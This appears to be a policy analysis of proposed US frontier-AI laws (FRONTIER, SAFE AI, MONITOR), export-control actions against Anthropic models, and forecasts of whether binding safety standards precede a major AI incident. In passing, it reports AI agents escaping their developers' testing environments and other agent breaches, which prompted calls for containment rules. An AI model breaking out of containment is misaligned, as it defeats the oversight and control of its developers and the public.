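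An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot create a duty for private companies unless a statute gives the president that power. A developer that skipped the review in the Trump administration's order and released its model to Americans would not break the order. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) is therefore wrong about the law when it describes a proposed licensing law as, in effect, formalizing the administration's current approach. The description may still be accurate about how companies behave, because a developer that wants government contracts and goodwill has good reason to wait for the review to end.

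The government did find one legal means of stopping a release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs a license for particular exports. According to Mills, the letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the department sent it after researchers found ways around the models' safety guardrails. Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, said that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems."

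This letter had legal force, since violating export controls can lead to heavy fines and prison. Export law covers transfers to other countries and to foreign nationals inside the United States, but it gives the department no general authority over a release to American users. Such an order could still stop a whole service, because a company with customers and staff from many countries may be unable to separate the Americans quickly. The letter also applied to one company's named models and did not set a level of safety that other developers had to reach, so it was a binding order but not a safety standard. Similarly, the FAA's grounding of the 737 MAX was not a new rule for designing aircraft.

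### Deadlines for the September accord

The voluntary accord of September 2026 originally had no deadlines. In early December the six companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is supposed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

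These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but they do not change the accord's legal status. The companies write the standards themselves, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who does not report until 2028.

Consumer law might give the promises a little force. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a developer would risk a lawsuit if it advertised an audit it had never commissioned, but probably not if it openly abandoned the accord.

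### The FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR bills

On 4 June 2026 six members of the House, three from each party, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call (2026) reported that the 269-page draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it also covered subjects far from frontier safety, such as disclosure of mass layoffs caused by AI. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its effect on state laws.

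The same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out its duties, which grow with the size of the developer:

- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents.
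- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a federally licensed private organization to judge continuously whether it has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

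The bill defined an acceptable level as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that would bring $10 billion in benefits would pass even with a 1 percent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, because the expected loss is $5 billion. The result also depends on the benefits and the probability of disaster, which nobody can measure well, and the developer would be paying the organization that estimates them.

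The strongest provision of the July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, renewable only on a new finding. A developer that disobeyed could owe $10 million per violation per day. But the bill would also make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so the administration might lose the option of using export law as it did against Anthropic.

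Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two rival proposals have appeared. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a full discussion draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

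| | FRONTIER, July 2026 | FRONTIER, revised | SAFE AI | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Company's own framework, with federal minimum requirements | No binding federal safety standards | Set by the government | Approval for each advanced model |
| Who evaluates | Licensed private organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations |
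| Power to block a model | Temporary emergency orders | Yes | Yes, before release and in emergencies | Yes, by withholding approval |
| State laws | Overrides those on transparency, audits and incident reports | Leaves stronger laws in place | Leaves stronger laws in place | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| Closest rung | Disclosure, with audits | Disclosure, with audits | Set safety level | Release approval |

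SAFE and MONITOR differ in roughly the way that the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 did. Under SAFE, a developer whose model met the standards could release it unless the Secretary of Commerce objected, while under MONITOR the developer would need approval first. Hashim and colleagues nevertheless consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, because the government would test models itself and could do so before a company used them internally. SAFE would also let the regulator set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight of AI research. In effect, the regulator could ban fully automated AI development, a danger that no other bill addresses directly.

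People disagree about whether private organizations or government officials should do the testing. Private evaluators can pay higher salaries and start sooner, but a company that chooses and pays its evaluator can also replace it. The July version of FRONTIER acknowledged this problem by ordering yearly reports on the evaluators' independence. Government evaluators avoid this conflict of interest but have to compete with AI companies for staff.

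The other main dispute has been over state law. The July bill targeted the laws of California, New York and Illinois, so it might have weakened existing duties before federal ones were ready. None of the newer versions does this. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling". Companies that want a single national rule, as carmakers did in 1966, have less reason to support such a bill.

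### When the bills would take effect

The July version of FRONTIER gave the regulator 180 days to write three sets of rules: minimum requirements for safety frameworks, a licensing system for the private evaluators, and criteria for deciding when a changed model counts as new. Agencies often miss deadlines like this, as they did with the Dodd-Frank financial rules.

SAFE would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the government's safety standards would apply from about September 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem.

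Eighteen months is short by historical standards. The first federal car standards took almost as long, even though they mostly copied existing practice. The new regulator would have to hire evaluators, develop tests that nobody has yet agreed on and write rules that can survive a lawsuit. Although the timeline is short, several generations of frontier models could come out before the standards apply. The emergency power fills part of this gap only if officials recognize the danger in time.

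None of these bills was close to becoming law in early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Every pending bill expires when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills. Democrats will control the next Congress. SAFE has one Republican sponsor, and Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised version.

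### How long governments took to respond to AI advances

The study that found a nearly sevenfold rise in AI regulatory events after ChatGPT's release also measured how long regulation took to follow new AI capabilities. For each of six milestones in language models, self-driving vehicles and protein structure prediction, its author recorded when developers announced the capability, when an official document first recognized it and when the first binding rule took effect. The study covers China, the EU, Britain and the United States from 2017 to the end of 2025.

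Governments often recognized new AI capabilities quickly, sometimes before they appeared. The EU's draft AI Act came out 19 months before ChatGPT and 23 months before GPT-4, so the study gives the EU negative recognition lags for both. That scoring is generous, because the draft contained no duties for general-purpose models. Governments took much longer to move from recognition to binding law.

China was the fastest to regulate every milestone for which it had a rule. It took 5 months for GPT-4, 8.5 months for ChatGPT and 9.5 months for self-driving vehicles, which took the United States 24 months. By the end of 2025, no government had a binding rule for AI that designs proteins or predicts their structure, such as AlphaFold 2, although such tools could help someone make a toxin.

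The study gives two medians for China, 10.2 months and 31 months. The lower one counts every milestone separately, so China's generative AI rules of August 2023 appear twice, as a response to ChatGPT and as a response to GPT-4. The higher one comes from a "collapsed" analysis, which seems to combine related milestones into a single technology.

The dates fit that explanation. OpenAI announced GPT-3, an earlier language model, in May 2020. China's rules on "deep synthesis", which cover text and images made by AI, took effect 31 months later, in January 2023. If language models count once, at 31 months, the median is 31 months, because self-driving vehicles took 9.5 months and protein prediction still has no binding rules. The EU also has two figures because the count can start from either model. Its duties for general-purpose models began 32 months after ChatGPT and 62 months after GPT-3.

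The two medians measure different things. A newly announced model in China soon came under some binding rule, often one that officials were already writing. But the country took two and a half years to write its first rule for language models as a technology. That longer figure is the better comparison with cars or aircraft, whose lags run from the first product, not the latest model.

The study gives no median for Britain or the United States because too many of their cases were right-censored. One American case was censored by a single day, because the data ended on 31 December 2025 and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Counting SB 53 would give the United States a lag of 37 months from ChatGPT's release, and counting Biden's reporting order instead would give 14 months.

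The study also treats any binding rule as the end of a lag, whether it concerns labels, political content or catastrophic risk. It counts the EU's duties from the date they applied; counting from the date of enforcement would add a year. With so few milestones, changing one date can move a median by years, as the Chinese figures show. The most useful finding is probably that Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT about 120 days after its release, faster than any government introduced a new rule, because it already had powers under European privacy law.

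### What prompted each rule

| Rule or proposal | What came before it | Main prompt |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2021 draft | Years of expert reports | Foreseen risk |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | ChatGPT | Product launch |
| China's generative AI measures | ChatGPT and its first Chinese rivals | Product launch |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Four years of bills | Foreseen risk and industrial policy |
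| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Researchers' warnings; in California, a veto | Foreseen risk |
| Voluntary review order, June 2026 | Mythos | A new model's abilities |
| September 2026 accord | Breaches by AI agents, whistleblowers | Probably incidents |
| FRONTIER Act | A draft from June, then the Hugging Face breach | Foreseen risk, then an incident |
| SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts | Breaches by AI agents, expert warnings | Incidents and foreseen risk |

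Unlike most of the drug and aviation laws, none of the five enacted laws in the first table followed a disaster. But governments may not have acted on foresight alone. The product launches mattered because they put AI in front of hundreds of millions of people, including legislators.

The study of regulatory lags examined the role of public attention by comparing news coverage, internet searches and a hand-made list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. Regulation accelerated when coverage of AI was most enthusiastic, so frightening news was not the only possible cause. But the study's statistical tests could not show whether attention caused the new rules or whether attention, AI capabilities and laws were all rising together.

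Since the summer of 2026, American politicians have increasingly pointed to incidents. When sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representative Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan. Another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, then asked for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The sponsors had published their long draft seven weeks earlier, so the breach can't explain the bill itself. Like the sulfanilamide deaths in 1937, it gave supporters of an existing proposal a reason to ask for more.

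In September, a coalition argued in a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), that the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts made mandatory, government-written standards necessary. Lieu's bill would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. He presented it as a response to the Hugging Face breach and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models. None of these events came close to a major incident.

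Politicians also give reasons for AI rules that have nothing to do with an AI incident. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, mentions developers losing control of their agents, but he also argues that Congress should not repeat its mistake of letting social media companies regulate themselves for a decade. He also cites the AI companies' own requests for rules. Like the airlines of the 1920s, these companies have a commercial motive for asking, since most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast.

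## Applying the base rates to frontier AI

If AI follows the historical lags, a national safety standard is decades away. The median lag of 31 years, counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, ends in 2053. The median that includes technologies that still have no such standard is 47 years, which ends in 2069. Even the 13-year median for a first binding rule of any kind ends in 2035.

Some governments have moved much faster on frontier AI than the base rates suggest. California gained the power to enforce its disclosure law 37 months after ChatGPT's release, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's testing duties after 44 months. Among the 11 technologies behind the base rates, only nuclear power had a national standard that soon. The United States still has no required safety level for frontier models, and the historical rate of 0.024 standards a year implies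 a 9 percent chance of one by the end of 2030.

A major incident came first in three of the 11 historical cases, which suggests a 73 percent chance that a binding AI standard will come before a major incident. But the formula for competing events gives a chance of only 8 percent, using the historical rate, 0.2 major AI incidents a year, and the median law-to-standard lag of 14.5 months.

The two answers differ because large single disasters were rare in the older technologies. In 371 combined years of waiting for a standard, only steamboats had one event that killed 50 people in the country that later set the standard. That is about 0.003 such events a year, and the estimate for AI is roughly 70 times higher. Legislators usually set a standard before the first major incident because they had decades to do it. The old cases are a poor guide to the order of events for AI, but they are still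 some evidence of how fast legislatures work.

AI's own record is a better starting point for that speed. Since ChatGPT's release, China, South Korea and the EU have each put a national rule on one of the top two rungs into force, while Britain and the United States have not. The five governments' waiting times add up to 15.6 years, which gives a rate of 0.19 a year. Leaving out China's rule, which mainly concerns what chatbots write, lowers the rate to 0.11. Adding more countries without such rules would lower it further, so 0.1 a year is a reasonable starting value, about four times the historical rate.

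### Reasons to expect a law sooner

The US government has already used existing legal powers to restrict AI models within days of their release. Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on Tuesday, 9 June 2026, and that Friday the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign users. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that the order forced a shutdown of the models. The government gave Anthropic no specific details of its security concern, according to *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access To Its Most Advanced AI* (Reuters, 2026). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the department lifted the controls less than three weeks after the order and that access began to return on 1 July.

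Three days is faster than any law in the historical tables. But officials who can already stop a model may feel less need for a new law. This power could also prevent some incidents, so it supports lowering the incident rate more than raising the rate of legislation.

Drafted bills are a stronger reason to expect a quick response to a major AI incident. Congress responded quickly to the *Moselle* explosion, Elixir Sulfanilamide and the Chatsworth train crash because each time a bill was already well advanced. By September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block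 unsafe models and override state AI laws.

A large number of bills doesn't mean a law is near, since members of Congress introduced more than 100 food and drug bills before the act of 1906. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted AI law as of 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which prohibits publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The Senate talks were the most likely route to a safety law in 2026, but Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) predicted "a rocky road ahead" because the two parties disagreed about how far to go.

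Public concern about AI now has support from officials and organized groups. A bipartisan coalition of 26 state attorneys general has urged Congress to pass rules on AI safety and transparency (Chen, 2026, *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*). Hiscott and Hendrycks describe Team Human, a new public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Earlier reforms depended more on this kind of support than on public fear.

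Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. The sponsors of the two strictest bills, SAFE and MONITOR, are mostly Democrats. This removes a common reason bills fail, which is that the majority never brings them to the floor.

States could set binding standards without the federal government. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring safeguards, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. His term ends in January 2027. A stricter state law would count as an American standard, as SB 53 does. Congress could prevent this by overriding state AI laws, but in March 2026 traders on Manifold gave only a 24 percent chance that it would do so by 3 January 2027. The Justice Department is also challenging state laws in court. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* predicted the order behind that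 effort. It also predicted that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional, which is still unresolved.

### Reasons to expect it later

Even with a majority, Democrats will need Republican votes to pass a safety law, because most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Republicans have faced the same obstacle in trying to override state AI laws. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* calculated before the 2026 elections that Republicans needed seven Democratic senators, and suggested a deal in which each side would get the law it wanted. But it said the opportunity would most likely come to nothing.

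President Trump can also veto a bill until his term ends in January 2029. Two thirds of each chamber can override him, but Congress has overridden only about 4 percent of presidential vetoes. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that his June order on frontier models explicitly forbids mandatory licensing. He might still sign a weaker bill, since between December 2025 and September 2026 he went from attacking state AI laws to publishing an accord that mentions future legislation.

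The accord could take the place of a law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, read it as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Recombinant DNA is the closest precedent, because Congress dropped its bills once most laboratories followed the NIH guidelines. But those guidelines were binding as grant conditions, and the fear of an epidemic was fading. If AI companies miss the accord's first deadlines, or another agent escapes, the accord could instead become evidence that promises are not enough.

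The industry's spending on lobbying is hard to measure. Chen estimates that AI lobbying in 2026 comes to $1.2 billion. All lobbying of the federal government cost about $4.4 billion in 2024, so the estimate is either too high or includes spending on states and elections. Economic dependence may restrain politicians more than lobbying does. Rugaber and colleagues point out that spending on data centers has sped up growth and lifted the stock market, which gives both parties a reason not to slow the companies down. The companies also disagree about regulation, and some have asked for it.

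Competition with China could hinder or encourage American legislation. It is the usual argument against strict rules, since a developer that waits for approval could lose its lead. But China has its own approval system for public chatbots, and the Commerce Department's June order shows that rivalry can also lead to controls. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to companies partly because it feared falling behind other countries, and the same law required licenses.

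### From arguments to a rate

These arguments can't be measured precisely, but the table turns them into explicit steps. It estimates how often the US federal government or a state would enact a required safety level for frontier AI.

| Step | Change | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| National standards for 11 older technologies | Start | 0.024 |
| Five governments' record on AI | About × 4 | 0.1 |
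| Recent incidents, drafted bills, organized concern, new Congress, state route | × 3 | 0.3 |
| Filibuster, veto, accord, economic dependence on AI | − one third | 0.2 |

The threefold increase comes partly from a 2023 workshop held by the forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Participants gave a 10 percent chance that by 2025 the United States would limit the computing power used in training, or 30 percent if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happened first. A catastrophe counted as moderate if it led a senior official of the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France to express concern publicly. The agent breaches of 2026 come close to meeting that definition, although few people would call them a disaster. Only five or six people answered each question on average, so the ratio is a rough guide.

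The reduction is only a third because neither the filibuster nor the presidential veto applies to states. For a federal law alone, a reduction of one half would be more suitable, and the rate would be 0.15. A plausible range for the combined rate is 0.1 to 0.4.

### Whether faster AI also means faster law

AI progress has shortened the first part of the political lag, in which officials notice a danger and respond. Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026. By early June the White House had created a voluntary review for frontier models, and by the end of September it had reached an accord with six companies. By comparison, British officials took more than 30 years after the first warnings about asbestos to produce a rule.

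The later parts of the lag have hardly changed. A regulator still has to hire staff, publish a proposal, read the comments and defend the rule in court. The SAFE bill allows 18 months for this. AI tools may help officials draft rules and analyze comments, but they don't shorten court schedules or the time companies have to object.

With 0.2 enactments and 0.2 major incidents a year, and 18 months between enactment and enforcement, the formula gives a 37 percent chance that enforcement comes before a major incident. If faster progress doubles both rates, Congress is still as likely as before to act first, but the chance that enforcement comes first falls to 27 percent. The government would have to cut the delay to nine months to bring that chance back to 37 percent.

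A more serious problem arises if AI changes fundamentally within one lag. A rule that covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations could miss a smaller model with the same abilities. The standard would then count as having come first even though it didn't cover the systems most likely to cause a disaster.

The incident rate could also jump. If AI systems took over most AI research and major incidents became ten times as frequent, the chance that an enforceable standard comes first would fall below 1 percent. Better defenses could instead lower the incident rate. We can't tell from the history of cars or drugs which is more likely, because neither technology improved its own design. The forecasts below assume that the rates stay within the ranges given, so they are more useful for the next few years than for the 2030s.

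### How earlier forecasts turned out

In August 2023 Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, bet Ezra Brodey that the United States would enact "major AI regulation" by 10 January 2025. Under the terms given in the foundation's *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?* (2023), Hammond would win $400 if it happened and pay $800 if it did not, so the bet made sense for him only if he thought the chance was above two thirds. The law did not have to be good or comprehensive, and rules in any one of several areas would have counted. Congress passed nothing that qualified, and Hammond lost.

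He knew that Congress usually does nothing, but he thought this base rate was misleading because Congress alternates between long inactivity and sudden action. His best example was the $2.2 trillion CARES Act, which Congress passed in March 2020, about two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. He expected a similar moment of realization about AI within 12 to 18 months. But people were already dying when Congress passed the CARES Act, so the harm came before the law. The act also mostly handed out money, which takes much less preparation than writing a technical standard.

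The 2023 workshop's forecasts were closer to what happened. Participants concluded that meaningful American policy action was unlikely before 2027, defining "meaningful" as reducing the risk of human extinction by more than a trivial amount. They gave a 15 percent chance of limits on computing capacity by 2027, and a 7 percent chance of rules that would stop models from calling themselves through their developers' interfaces. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the United States has neither.

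But the workshop's participants also gave only a 15 percent chance that the government would require reports on large training runs by 2026. Within months, President Biden's order required them. The order lasted one year and 82 days before Trump revoked it, according to *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*. The participants underestimated the pace of technology too. They gave a 45 percent chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4 by 2027, and models with downloadable weights matched it in 2024.

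A Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, makes these forecasts comparable. A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The table also includes the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US*, and *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* by RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023).

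| Forecast | When | Chance given | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond: major US AI law by 10 January 2025 | August 2023 | At least 67% | No | At least 0.44 |
| Workshop: US reporting duty for large training runs by 2026 | 2023 | 15% | Yes, later revoked | 0.72 |
| Workshop: US limits on training compute by 2025, without a catastrophe | 2023 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| RyanBeck and colleagues: EU rules for foundation models | At close, July 2024 | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
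| RAND Forecasting Initiative: US law regulating AI before 2026 | At close | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Manifold: US law requiring safety evaluation or licensing in force before 2026 | December 2025 | 34% | No | 0.12 |

The two near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because forecasters gave those answers when the outcome was almost certain. On Manifold, by contrast, four traders still put the chance of such a law at 34 percent with only weeks left and none close to passing. They also rated a law before 2029 as more likely than one before 2030, which is logically impossible.

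Predictions that Congress would not act have been correct every time so far. Polymarket's question on an AI safety bill in 2025 also resolved No, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*. Forecasters made their biggest error on reporting duties, where they underestimated the chance that the president would act without Congress. None of these questions covered states, which have produced the only binding frontier AI rules now in force in the United States.

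In 2023 the Bristol AI Safety Centre forecast whether governments would have time to agree on a treaty limiting AI training, and that forecast is still open. The Centre started from a "risk awareness moment", after which leaders are worried enough to consider extreme measures. It gave a 44 percent chance that American policymakers had already reached this point and, if not, a 60 percent chance that they would by 2026. It then used an estimate by the researcher Oliver Guest that a treaty would take about four more years, with a 70 percent chance of coming into force within six months after that. The first inspections might take another six months.

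If the summer of 2026 was such a moment, this schedule puts a treaty in 2030 and the first inspections in 2031. That is doubtful, because the White House responded with a voluntary accord and no government has responded by proposing binding limits to other governments. The forecast also put the chance of a treaty arriving in time to be useful at 40 percent or more. That figure relied on a survey of forecasts with a median date of 2045 for AI that transforms the economy, and it would be lower for anyone who expects such AI within a few years.

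### What prediction markets expected

Metaculus has the largest group of forecasters on American AI law. By 26 July 2026, 820 people had answered its question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, and they put the chance at 21 percent. Under the rules of Manifold's version, a law or order qualifies if it places at least one new safety requirement on a private company because of its model's general capabilities. Requiring incident reports would be enough, so the question also covers disclosure duties. The voluntary review order and the September accord don't qualify.

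Other markets use broader or narrower definitions. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* records a Polymarket question that would count any law restricting some uses of AI or requiring human oversight. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* shows a Kalshi question that would count a ban on exporting AI products to particular countries. Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* (2026) is narrower, requiring a statute or a final agency rule aimed at the most capable models.

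| Market | Question | Date | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Whether the US will enact "an AI safety federal statute or executive order" in 2026 | 26 July 2026 | 21% |
| Manifold | The same question | May 2026 | 26% |
| Manifold | "Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?" | June 2026 | 35% |
| Polymarket, in ClearMarket | "U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027" | 3 June 2026 | 9% |
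| Kalshi, in Solflare | "Will AI regulation become law in 2026?" | March 2026 | 32% |
| Metaculus, in RyanBeck and colleagues | A federal law, regulation or order "mandating safety checks for AI models" before 20 January 2029 | About October 2025 | 25% |

The prices are inconsistent, since the strictest question, on Mythos-class models, had the highest chance and the fairly broad Polymarket question had the lowest. Polymarket's price was 30 percent on 18 May, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, and fell to 9 percent in 16 days. The market had only about $1,900 in liquidity, so a few bets could move the price that far. All five questions about 2026 will probably resolve No because no bill is close to passing, though an executive order could still change the Metaculus and Manifold results.

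The question about January 2029 is the most useful because it covers more than one session of Congress. Its forecast probability was 35 percent in August 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), and later fell to 25 percent, which implies about 0.09 enactments a year. Metaculus forecasters gave the lower figure before Mythos, the agent breaches and the midterm elections, and it leaves out state laws. Doubling the annual rate to account for these gives about 0.18, close to the 0.2 reached by adjusting the historical rate.

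### The forecast

The table gives the chance that each kind of rule is enforceable before the first incident at each threshold. American rules include state laws. Incidents count wherever they happen, so the same incident rate applies to the EU and the United States. That rate is 0.2 a year if AI only has to contribute materially, and 0.1 if it has to be the main cause. In the table, *a* is the yearly rate of enactment and *d* is the number of years from enactment to enforcement. The ranges come from varying the incident rate between 0.05 and 0.5 for material contribution, and between 0.04 and 0.25 for main cause.

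| Rule | One death | 50 deaths or $1 billion, if Minab or Binance counts | 50 deaths or $1 billion, if neither counts | 50 deaths or $1 billion, AI the main cause | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US disclosure duty | Almost settled: incident first | Settled: rule first | Settled: rule first | Settled: rule first | In force January 2026 |
| US required safety level | Almost settled: incident first | Settled: incident first | 37% (13–74%) | 57% (31–78%) | *a* = 0.2, *d* = 1.5 |
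| US release approval | Almost settled: incident first | Settled: incident first | 13% (3–45%) | 27% (10–51%) | *a* = 0.05, *d* = 2 |
| EU disclosure duty | Almost settled: incident first | Incident first if Minab counts, otherwise rule first | Settled: rule first | Settled: rule first | Enforceable August 2026 |
| EU required testing | Almost settled: incident first | Incident first if Minab counts, otherwise rule first | Settled: rule first | Settled: rule first | Enforceable August 2026 |
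| EU release approval | Almost settled: incident first | Settled: incident first | 9% (2–34%) | 19% (6–40%) | *a* = 0.03, *d* = 2 |

The one-death column is almost settled because only one of the deaths alleged in lawsuits from 2024 and 2025 needs to be confirmed.

For the EU, the answer at the higher threshold depends on which incident and which start date a forecaster uses. The Minab strike happened in February 2026, before the Commission could enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The Binance theft happened in October, after enforcement became possible. A forecaster who counts from August 2025, when the duties began to apply, would put the European rules before both. The EU's row for required testing covers a duty to test models and reduce risks, not a fixed level of safety.

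Release approval has lower rates because it has fewer supporters. Of the three main bills in Congress, only MONITOR would require approval for each advanced model. The rate is still well above zero because Congress adopted approval systems early for antitoxins, aircraft and nuclear power. The EU's rate is lower still. The Commission has only just begun to enforce the AI Act, which took more than three years to pass after the first draft, so a new approval law before 2030 would be fast for the EU.

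The 37 percent estimate for an American safety level assumes that neither Minab nor Binance counts as a major incident. If there is an even chance that at least one of them does, that estimate falls to about 19 percent, and the estimate for American release approval falls from 13 to 7 percent. These lower figures are better for someone who uses the default definition of a major incident and is undecided about the two cases.

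Again assuming that neither case counts, the chances by the end of 2030 are 23 percent that an American safety level becomes enforceable first, 49 percent that a major incident comes first, and 27 percent that neither has happened.

If state laws don't count, the American disclosure row is no longer settled. A federal disclosure duty is easier to pass than a required safety level, because companies already publish safety frameworks and have often asked for one national rule. At a rate of 0.3 enactments a year, with six months between enactment and enforcement, the duty has a 54 percent chance of coming before a major incident.

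### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time for an American safety level, starting from the central estimate of 37 percent.

| Input | Favorable value | Chance the rule comes first | Unfavorable value | Chance the rule comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major incidents per year | 0.05 | 74% | 0.5 | 13% |
| Enactments per year | 0.4 | 49% | 0.1 | 25% |
| Delay before enforcement | 6 months | 45% | 3 years | 27% |

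The incident rate matters most, partly because it is the least certain input, with a tenfold range. It also has the largest effect when all three inputs change by the same proportion. Halving the incident rate raises the chance that binding standards come first from 37 to 57 percent, while doubling the rate of enactment raises it to 49 percent and halving the delay raises it to 43 percent. A lower incident rate both gives legislators more time to pass the law and makes an incident less likely while the regulator prepares to enforce it.

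If all three inputs are wrong in the same direction, the chance that standards come first can be as low as 4 percent or as high as 87 percent, so the ranges in the forecast table understate the uncertainty. More capable models would probably bring both more incidents and more laws, which makes these extremes less likely. Companies might also become more careful as soon as a law passes. If that halved the incident rate during the 18 months before enforcement, the chance would rise from 37 to 43 percent, the same increase as halving the delay would give.

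Passing a bill soon would make it much more likely that binding standards come before a major incident, but would not guarantee it. If Congress enacted SAFE in March 2027 and its standards applied from September 2028, there would still be a 30 percent chance of a major incident before then, assuming a rate of 0.2 a year.
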